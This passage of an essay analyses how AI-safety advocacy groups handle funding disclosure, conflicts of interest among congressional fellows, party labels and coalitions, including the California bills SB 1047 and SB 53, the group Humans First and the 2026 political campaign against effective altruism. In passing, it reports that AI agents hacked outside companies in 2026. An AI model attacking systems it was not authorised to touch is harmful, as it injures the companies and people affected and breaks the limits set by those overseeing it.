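If the fellow discloses the shareholding, the senator knows to question the number and can ask someone else for another, but still doesn't know what the right number is. Other offices negotiating over the bill won't learn of the shareholding unless the disclosure is public. Fellows can also disclose only what they know, which may not be much if their salary comes from a donor-advised fund.

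If the fellow is recused from work on the clause, the office needs somebody else who understands training costs, and the most available expert may be a lobbyist for Company A. The senator might also choose the lower cutoff anyway if the fellow has already spent months explaining why advanced models are dangerous. Stretton saw this problem and said that fellows should not educate lawmakers on topics where their backers could gain. That would prevent this kind of influence, but it would also rule out most of the work the fellow was there to do.

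In 2023 the offices relied mainly on supervision. Senator Martin Heinrich's spokesperson told Bordelon that the senator's fellow always worked under senior aides, and the House Science Committee said its fellow worked under policy staff. A good aide will catch an exemption written for a single company, and the senator answers to voters for the bill. But an aide who doesn't know what a training run costs probably won't notice that a $25 million figure in a bill should have been $100 million. Offices took fellows because they lacked that knowledge, so they are least able to check the work they most need fellows to do.

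An office could combine the three approaches. The fellow would disclose the tie and write up several cutoffs, listing the companies each would cover. A colleague without the tie would show the list to an outside expert and one of the smaller companies, then choose a cutoff. This keeps the fellow's expertise and moves the decision to someone else, but a busy office may not have time for it.

Experiments suggest that disclosure alone is a poor safeguard. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore had people guess the value of a jar of coins with help from advisers who had seen it up close. Some advisers earned more when the guess was too high. Those who kept this secret suggested about $20 on average, while those who had to disclose it suggested about $24. People who were told of the conflict discounted the advice, but not by enough, and guessed higher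 than those who weren't told. One explanation is that advisers felt freer to exaggerate once they had given a warning.

Readers can also discount research too much when they learn who funded it. *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures* (Kesselheim et al., 2012) gave 269 American internists summaries of invented drug trials that varied in quality and funder. Industry funding roughly halved the odds that doctors would be willing to prescribe a drug, compared with funding from the National Institutes of Health (odds ratio 0.52), and doctors discounted rigorous trials as well as weak ones. Congressional staff might behave differently from students with a coin jar or doctors reading abstracts, but both results favor giving people a way to check advice as well as a warning about who paid for it.

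### Three choices about names

Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving in November 2025, mainly, it said, because it now worked with many donors. It had directed more than $100 million from donors other than Good Ventures in 2024, and more than twice as much in 2025 by the time of the announcement (Coefficient Giving, 2025). It turned its programs into funds that other philanthropists could join. It said it chose the name because a coefficient multiplies whatever it is paired with.

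A staff member gave another reason for the name change in *Open Philanthropy Is Now Coefficient Giving*, a post on the effective altruism forum. Journalists had come to meetings thinking the organization was part of OpenAI, and potential grantees had confused it with the Open Society Foundations, George Soros's philanthropy. The staff member also wrote that the organization's relationship with effective altruism had not changed and that it would keep funding groups that help the movement grow.

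An outsider could suspect, on thin evidence, that the organization also wanted to leave behind a name that Politico had made notorious. The announcement and the press release never use the words "effective altruism", but they were addressed to prospective donors, and the forum post was just as public. Old web pages carry a note giving the former name, which would be a poor way to hide the connection. The change does create a little more work for readers, who now have to know that the funder in a 2023 article and the funder in a 2026 one are the same.

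Anthropic's leaders have put more distance between themselves and effective altruism. Daniela Amodei, the company's president, told Wired in 2025 that she did not identify with the terminology and thought the term a bit outdated. eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026), an AFP report, describes her brother Dario, the chief executive, as a key figure in the movement's early days who now distances himself from it. According to a photo caption on the same page, he denies any link at all.

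A person can honestly say they no longer identify with effective altruism, or never liked the name, but denying any link to it would be much harder for Anthropic's leaders to defend. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, is married to Daniela Amodei, was once Dario's roommate, and now works at Anthropic. Moskovitz took part in the company's $124 million investment round in 2021. An anonymous 2025 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Anthropic is not being consistently candid about their connection to EA*, accused the company's leaders of playing down such ties. The critics have a point that "I don't identify with it" is an incomplete answer, because it covers only belief and most people who ask want to know about money, family and influence.

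The Centre for Effective Altruism could hardly have done the same, since it supports the movement and has the label in its name. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) reports that critics called the Trump administration's attack on the movement for promoting AI "doom" a distraction from growing public concern. Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre, told AFP that he saw the scrutiny as a chance to open up. He thought the movement's ideas were "just strange enough" that people sincerely misread them, and he stressed that global health had received more of its money than AI for many years. He cited attendance at the movement's October conference in New York as a sign of recovery. Attendance measures enthusiasm among people who already like the movement, so it is weak evidence of whether the Centre's explanations have persuaded anyone else.

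How much the effective altruism label hurts an organization depends on who hears it. Rethink Priorities, a research group with roots in the movement, surveyed more than 6,000 American adults in 2022 and estimated that between about 3% and 7% had heard of effective altruism, depending on how strictly it checked their answers. Most voters at that time would have had no reaction to the name. Awareness is probably higher now, because the survey came before the collapse of FTX and long before the White House took an interest. Journalists, congressional staff and donors, whom these organizations deal with every day, knew the name earlier than the public did.

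### Tact and candor

Organizations also have to decide how much of what they believe to tell policymakers. *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy* (2023), by Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour of the AI company Conjecture, attacked people in AI safety who privately wanted to stop the race to build superhuman AI but publicly supported milder measures. It argued that this was dishonest and self-defeating, because if everyone who holds an alarming view softens it in public, each of them concludes that hardly anyone shares it, and officials never learn how worried the experts are.

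In its 2024 communications strategy, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that has warned about advanced AI for two decades, set itself the goal of persuading the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. It said it would be blunt about this and leave political posturing to others. Because MIRI states this goal openly, the group can't be a front for it.

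The case for tact is that a listener who hears the most extreme conclusion first may stop listening. Tactful advocates want to avoid reactions like Suresh Venkatasubramanian's *Terminator* remark in the Politico article. A senator can also support safety tests without having a view on human extinction, and an adviser can discuss the tests on their own merits without being deceptive. But an adviser who conceals a belief that would change how the senator reads the advice is being deceptive. An adviser who backs a testing rule mainly as a first step toward a shutdown should say so, because a senator who opposes a shutdown would want to know.

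In July 2026, employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter saying that society may need "the option to buy time" to deal with emerging risks (quoted in Reece, 2026). In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Zvi Mowshowitz said he would have been more explicit about existential risk, but he called the letter masterful because it asked for the groundwork for a future intervention without demanding one now. He thought a stronger text would have attracted fewer signatures. The letter had 1,134 signatories on the day it appeared, according to the copy of the list that akrolsmir (2026) saved under the same title. Nearly a quarter of them (267) signed anonymously, despite the letter's careful wording.

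### How a donor list became evidence

The letter was attacked despite its wording. On 29 October 2026 the Stanford Review, a student paper, published Justin Wang's investigation, *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*. It described the letter as a call for the government to slow AI development and alleged a premeditated effort by effective altruists to win public support for a mandatory slowdown.

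Much of Wang's evidence came from pages that organizations had published voluntarily. The letter acknowledged support from two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI. Wang connected Encode to the movement through the financial supporters listed on its website, and Guidelight through its leaders. One of those leaders, Page Hedley, also advises the Forecasting Research Institute, whose transparency page shows that most of its money comes from Coefficient Giving. Wang also found that Hedley has had an account on the effective altruism forum since 2015 and gave a talk at a movement conference in 2016.

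The links are real, but several are too weak to support Wang's conclusion. He notes that Hedley was a director at Longview Philanthropy, which had received $17.9 million from Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund, but Hedley held that post in 2024 and 2025, after FTX had collapsed. Guidelight's other leader, Steven Adler, had worked at the Roots of Progress Institute, but it promotes technological progress, so his job there is little reason to link him to a campaign to slow it. Shared donors and old jobs make it likely that the organizers knew one another. To show that they planned the campaign in advance, Wang would need messages or plans from before 21 July, when OpenAI and Hugging Face disclosed the security incident that he says the network exploited.

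Openness thus hurt Encode and the Forecasting Research Institute in a way that a more secretive group would have avoided, at least for a while. But secrecy did not protect Horizon. The Washington Examiner reported Good Ventures' $11.8 million grant even though Horizon had left the name out of its own return, and reporters could add that Horizon had declined to give its funding share. Because Encode had disclosed its donors, Wang could object to who they were but could not accuse Encode of hiding them.

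Individuals should be ready to disclose their affiliations too. The 2022 call for fellows valued "translators" who could move between the movement and the rest of Washington, and people in that role will eventually be asked about their own ties. A fellow with an old forum account should assume that a reporter can find it. Preparing a short, accurate answer is safer than improvising a denial. The answer should cover which groups the fellow belonged to, who pays the fellow's salary, who first funded the program, and where the fellow disagrees with them. Fellows don't need to open every meeting with this, but they should tell a supervisor before being assigned a bill in which the funder has an interest, and give the same answer to anyone who asks directly.

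## Choosing allies and avoiding a party label

Even a fellow who is honest about who pays their salary has an interest in how the account sounds, but outsiders can also judge an organization by its allies. If a group with no special fear of an AI catastrophe backs the same bill as a group that has one, pressure from a funder doesn't explain the support of both, unless the same donor funds them. When five organizations that depend on the same foundation's grants sign a letter, their signatures are little more evidence of independent support than one would be.

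A reporter checking an alliance would ask whether the ally would survive if its partner's main donor left, whether the same people founded or ran both groups, and whether the two have ever opposed each other on something they cared about. Disagreement is the hardest sign of independence to fake, because both sides usually lose something by it.

### California's AI bills

State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 (2024) would have imposed safety duties on developers of the most powerful AI models. In California, a bill's sponsors are outside groups that help draft and promote it. An analysis by the state Senate Judiciary Committee lists SB 1047's sponsors as Encode Justice (now Encode AI), Economic Security California Action, and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the lobbying arm of a San Francisco nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risk.

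Economic Security California Action had its own reason to support the bill. Its announcement, *Landmark CA legislation would create 'public cloud' allowing equitable AI access* (2024), led with CalCompute, a public computing cluster the bill would have created, and mentioned safety guardrails only afterwards. In a California Senate press release, its director, Teri Olle, presented the bill as a way to hold Big Tech accountable for its "outsized influence and unchecked power". Critics of licensing had feared that safety rules would protect the leading companies from smaller rivals. A public cluster would instead help people who can't afford the computing power those companies own. Labor organizations also supported the bill, and industry associations opposed it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

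Wiener tried again with SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later. Economic Security California Action and Encode stayed on as sponsors, and the Secure AI Project joined them. In *Victory! Governor Signs SB 53* (2025), Economic Security California Action described a multi-year joint campaign and again mentioned access to computing before safety. It had kept this priority for nineteen months, which suggests that the priority was its own. The alliance is also evidence against agenda displacement, since its members put both concerns into one bill.

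The sponsors' funding is less clearly separate. Legislative records name a bill's sponsors but not the sponsors' donors. Some of Encode's donors have ties to effective altruism, as Justin Wang pointed out, and the Center for AI Safety has taken money from Open Philanthropy. Most of the evidence of independence therefore comes from Economic Security California Action, whose funding a reporter would also need to check. A critic could also point to Anthropic, which the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee lists among SB 53's supporters.

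The coalition did not keep SB 53 free of a party label. The Senate passed the bill 37–0 in May 2025, with Republicans in favor (California Legislature, 2025). In July, Wiener expanded it with new transparency rules (Encode AI, 2025). The Senate approved the final version 29–8, and the bill's listed authors were all Democrats (LegiScan, *CA SB53*, 2025). The new rules may explain the lost votes better than partisanship does. Either way, Wiener could pass the bill with Democratic votes alone, which was impossible in Congress in 2025 because Republicans controlled both chambers.

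### Fellows in both parties' offices

Nine of Horizon's congressional placements were with Republicans and six were with Democrats, a split that doesn't suggest it favors either party. If a coin toss decided each placement, nine or more would go to Republicans about 30% of the time. The Heritage Foundation, a prominent conservative think tank, has also taken Horizon fellows, according to the Washington Examiner.

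This record weakens the claim that Horizon is an arm of the Democratic Party. It is weaker evidence against the claim that Horizon is a front for effective altruism, because the same nonprofit pays the fellows in every office, although each host supervises its own fellow. The best evidence against that claim would be a fellow, at Heritage or elsewhere, whose work plainly displeased the funders. Some fellows have published critical essays, which are partial evidence.

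Placing fellows with both parties can also spread a single policy. The Examiner found two fellows whose profiles on Horizon's website mention export controls. One had worked in support of the controls at the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and the other had researched them at the Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers them. Both received offers to continue in government. A suspicious reader could take the balanced list of hosts as a sign of effective lobbying, though, as with Senator Banks's bill, the placements don't prove there was a plan.

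The Bull Moose Project, an "America First" advocacy group, accused the whole movement of hiring enough Republicans to look bipartisan while its staff, donors and agenda stay Democratic. The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026) quotes the group's conclusion.

### Good Ventures and conservative groups

The accusation had some basis. Forlini cites a 2024 survey in which 70% of effective altruists leaned left. After that year's election, an Open Philanthropy official who worked on AI policy grants acknowledged that most people in the field were left of center. He also confirmed that Good Ventures did not consider itself the right funder for some kinds of right-of-center AI advocacy. He said the limits were fuzzy and that Good Ventures did fund work with Republicans, including Horizon's. He wrote that other donors had millions of dollars available for conservative groups,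 but that good proposals were lacking.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the nonprofit Lightcone Infrastructure, gave a harsher account in the podcast episode *Oliver Habryka on OpenPhil and GoodVentures*. He said that Dustin Moskovitz became more worried about his reputation around mid-2023 or early 2024, and that after that a project could get a grant only if it was obviously safe for his reputation. The hosts warned that the episode was one-sided, and Habryka's organization had lost Good Ventures' support. In October 2025 Open Philanthropy announced that Good Ventures would consider a wider range of right-of-center AI policy work, case by case.

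The limits probably worsened the field's political lean, because founders who hoped for money from the largest donor had a reason to avoid working with the right. But the limits also made a conservative group's support for a bill better evidence of independence, because a group that couldn't get a grant from Good Ventures had to find another donor.

### Humans First

Humans First is an advocacy group for stronger controls on AI. Oliver Zhang and Arunim Agarwal incorporated it in California while they worked at the Center for AI Safety, according to The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars*, by the conservative writer Jordan Schachtel. The group introduced itself as a nonpartisan movement of everyday people and held nine town halls in a few weeks in March 2026.

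A Spitfire News reporter attended one of the meetings, in a Manhattan church. All three organizers who spoke had a background in left-wing organizing. Joe Allen, a former correspondent for Steve Bannon's podcast *War Room*, sat in a back corner. Amy Kremer, who helped organize the rally in Washington on 6 January 2021, directed the group's conservative outreach.

Schachtel called the group "astroturf", meaning a fake grassroots movement. He wrote that the Center for AI Safety had received more than $12 million from Coefficient Giving, and that the founders' names were missing from the Humans First website. NBC News' *MAGA and progressives unite to push back on big AI* reported that David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, shared the essay during the Manhattan meeting in a post that drew more than 21 million views.

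The people involved rejected the charge. Jeremy Ornstein, one of the organizers, told NBC that the Center for AI Safety had incubated the group and lent it money, which the group would repay from individual donations. Allen said that any attempt to tell him what to say would fail. The Center for AI Safety replied that the less influence effective altruism had on AI safety, the better. An organizer also told the Spitfire reporter about the incubation when she asked, but if Schachtel is right about the website, ordinary visitors had no easy way to learn of it.

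A month after the Manhattan meeting, Humans First gave up the cross-party format and relaunched as a conservative organization under Kremer. She told the Washington Examiner that the left and right work differently and use different vocabularies. The group's support for Florida governor Ron DeSantis's AI Bill of Rights was another source of strain. The bill would stop children from opening accounts with chatbot companions without a parent's permission, but opponents feared it would force adults to show identification. Nearly everyone at the Manhattan meeting had raised a hand when asked if they worried about mass surveillance.

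Kremer also told the Examiner that Moskovitz had not given to the Center for AI Safety for several years, that Humans First had become separate before she joined, and that Humans First had taken no money from him. This doesn't fully settle whether his money supported the group, because its starting loan came from an organization he had helped to fund. Publishing the loan's size and repayment date would help.

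Humans First has more clearly disagreed with the effective altruism movement. Its first campaign asked politicians to refuse money from eleven AI companies, including Anthropic. In October 2026 it issued an "America First AI Policy" that included visa restrictions (Gold, 2026, *Conservative AI safety group proposes export controls, visa restrictions*). Some effective altruists favor open borders, so a group that took its platform from the movement probably wouldn't have included those restrictions.

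But its best-known request would have pleased many of them. In May 2026, more than 60 Trump allies, including Bannon, signed a Humans First letter urging the president to have the government test and approve the most powerful models before release. Axios' *60+ MAGA allies tell Trump to vet AI before release* (2026) quotes the letter's attack on "unelected elites". Mandatory approval is close to the licensing regime Jeff Alstott of RAND proposed in 2023. Google, Microsoft and xAI had already agreed to give the government early access to their models, according to the Washington Examiner's *Conservative group urges Trump to test most powerful AI models*, so the letter's main new request was to make the review compulsory.

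Populist conservatives had their own reasons to want AI rules. Woolf's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* describes how Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, learned in 2025 of a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws. The ban would have undone a law to protect children that her legislature had just passed. In Semafor's *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, Michael Toscano of the conservative Institute for Family Studies said that Trump's main AI adviser represented Big Tech and not the president's base.

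In its first weeks, Humans First came close to being a front, because it presented itself as a popular movement and did little to publicize who had set it up. The claim that Kremer, Bannon and Allen were carrying out effective altruism's plan is much weaker. Even after the relaunch, Berrien's Daily Wire article *Fake MAGA?* accused the group of posing as conservative while using a left-wing network to organize protests against data centers.

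A looser alliance is harder to attack in this way. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, convened left-wing and right-wing groups to write *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). It was signed by 313 organizations and 908 individuals, including Bannon and Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser. The signatories share no budget or chair. The declaration is good evidence that worry about AI is widespread, but signing it commits them to very little, so they might not support the same bill.

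### The campaign against effective altruism

Sacks had begun attacking the movement before Humans First appeared. In November 2025, according to Fortune (2025), he said that "propaganda money" from Open Philanthropy had turned Americans against AI. Sacks, who called the network the "Doomer Industrial Complex", cited polling in which 83% of people in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39% in the United States. The two countries differ in too many ways for that gap to show how the donations affected opinion. A better test would compare American opinion before and after the donations.

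Conservative newspapers also examined the funding. In January 2026 the Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* looked at the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which pays reporters' salaries at outlets such as Bloomberg and NBC News and names Open Philanthropy as its largest donor. The center replied that donors have no say over what fellows write. Both the arrangement and the defense closely resemble Horizon's.

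The administration took up the attack in September 2026, after AI agents had hacked outside companies and several AI executives had called for slower development. Trump called the fear of an AI takeover a hoax. Scribner (2026) reported in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* that the Defense Department posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X, and that its under secretary Emil Michael told Fox News the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology. The same week, Shyam Sankar, an executive at the software company Palantir, compared the movement to Lenin's revolutionary vanguard in *The Dangerous Ideology Behind the AI Warnings* (2026).

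A memo attacking effective altruism then circulated inside the White House. Curi and Caputo (2026) reported in *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"* that a Trump political adviser who did not work there had written it. The news agency AFP called it a White House memo, which makes it sound more official than it was. The adviser wrote that effective altruism puts foreigners before citizens and "shrimp over families", and also raised abortion, veganism and rights for digital minds. The adviser named Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as a builder of the network, though Amodei denies being a member.

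The memo clearly tries to give AI testing a party label. Its points about shrimp and abortion give a conservative who has no view on AI testing a reason to distrust the people who propose it, even though those points are irrelevant to whether an AI model is dangerous or whether a testing rule would work.

### What the attacks changed

Forlini suggests that the campaign may have backfired, because hostility to AI seemed to grow after it began. She cites a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. The poll shows that the worry extends far beyond effective altruists, but it doesn't measure how the attacks affected that worry. News of the hacking incidents came out in the same weeks and could have frightened people regardless of what the Defense Department did. To measure the campaign's effect, pollsters would need to ask the same question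 before and after it, and compare Republicans with Democrats. A widening gap between the parties would suggest that the campaign had succeeded in making the issue partisan, even if the overall figure rose.

The administration's policy did not follow its rhetoric closely. In early November, Trump said he did not mind guardrails as long as they did not leave the country far behind China, according to Reuters's *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). By 3 December, six companies, including Anthropic, had agreed with the White House to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors, according to a later Reuters report. Trump still told foreign leaders that he opposed robust regulation. Pressure from his own supporters may have contributed to the shift. According to Raw Story's *Trump's tech allies are losing a fight they didn't see coming*, such pressure forced changes to an earlier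 executive order.

Effective altruists also had critics on the left. In *What's the Matter With Effective Altruism?*, published in The Nation, Futrelle (2026) mocked Trump's campaign but thought the movement's excesses went far beyond its warnings about AI. In *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, published in The New Republic, Gyauch-Lewis (2026) argued that Silicon Valley's elite had embraced the movement because it justified hoarding wealth. Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, wanted humanists to take the lead instead. These critics object to the movement's wealth and its closeness to AI companies, so a group could not satisfy them just by hiring more Republicans.

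### Advice on coalitions, and election money

AI safety strategists disagree about how broad an alliance should be. *AI safety can't afford a second cause*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that advocates should engage only in the politics their goal requires, such as rules on computing power, and keep quiet about everything else. It gives the example of an astronomer who warns of an asteroid and then keeps tweeting about zoning, which would lead people to doubt that the asteroid was real. The essay also recommends cultivating champions in both parties, and attributes the polarization of climate change partly to activists who took up every other left-wing cause.

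Some readers disagreed. One thought the movement had missed a chance by avoiding the left, whose suspicion of commercial motives might have stopped safety-minded people from joining AI companies. Another pointed out that many right-wing voters support action on climate change, so the comparison is too simple.

*Preventing AI safety politicization*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommends cross-party statements so that no group becomes the issue's symbolic owner. It also advises some distance from AI ethics, the study of problems such as biased models, because the public associates that field with the left. California's experience is a reason not to keep too much distance. The backers of Wiener's bills gained labor support and a partner with its own motives by working with people who had other concerns. An advocate in Washington suggested a narrower rule of endorsing only bills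 with sponsors from both parties. SB 53 became law without meeting that test, but the rule makes more sense in Congress.

Tailoring the message to each party has risks too. An advocate who wanted to reach conservatives listed ways the left could use AI against them, and a reader replied that liberals might then decide to build it. Giving each side reasons that won't backfire if the other side hears them is safer. Max Bodach of the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation told NBC News, in *From Steve Bannon to Elizabeth Warren, bipartisan backlash erupts*, that he expected more "horseshoe" coalitions, in which center-left critics of Big Tech join right-wing populists. Such partners can work together on a bill for different reasons.

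Well-funded opponents can still try to break up these coalitions. The LessWrong essay also says climate change became polarized because the affected industries paid for it. In AI, some of the money goes through super PACs, political committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Sacks had launched his own by April 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Spitfire News reported that AI companies also spent millions against Alex Bores, a candidate for Congress in New York who wanted to regulate them. On the other side, Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates of both parties who favor AI safeguards.

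Anthropic's gift makes it harder for advocates of regulation to show that their allies' money is separate from the industry's. A charity such as Horizon is barred from taking part in election campaigns, but its donors are not, and reporters can look up many of their contributions in federal records. Moskovitz has given large sums to Democrats, so opponents can label anything he funds as Democratic, even a fellowship with more Republican hosts than Democratic ones.
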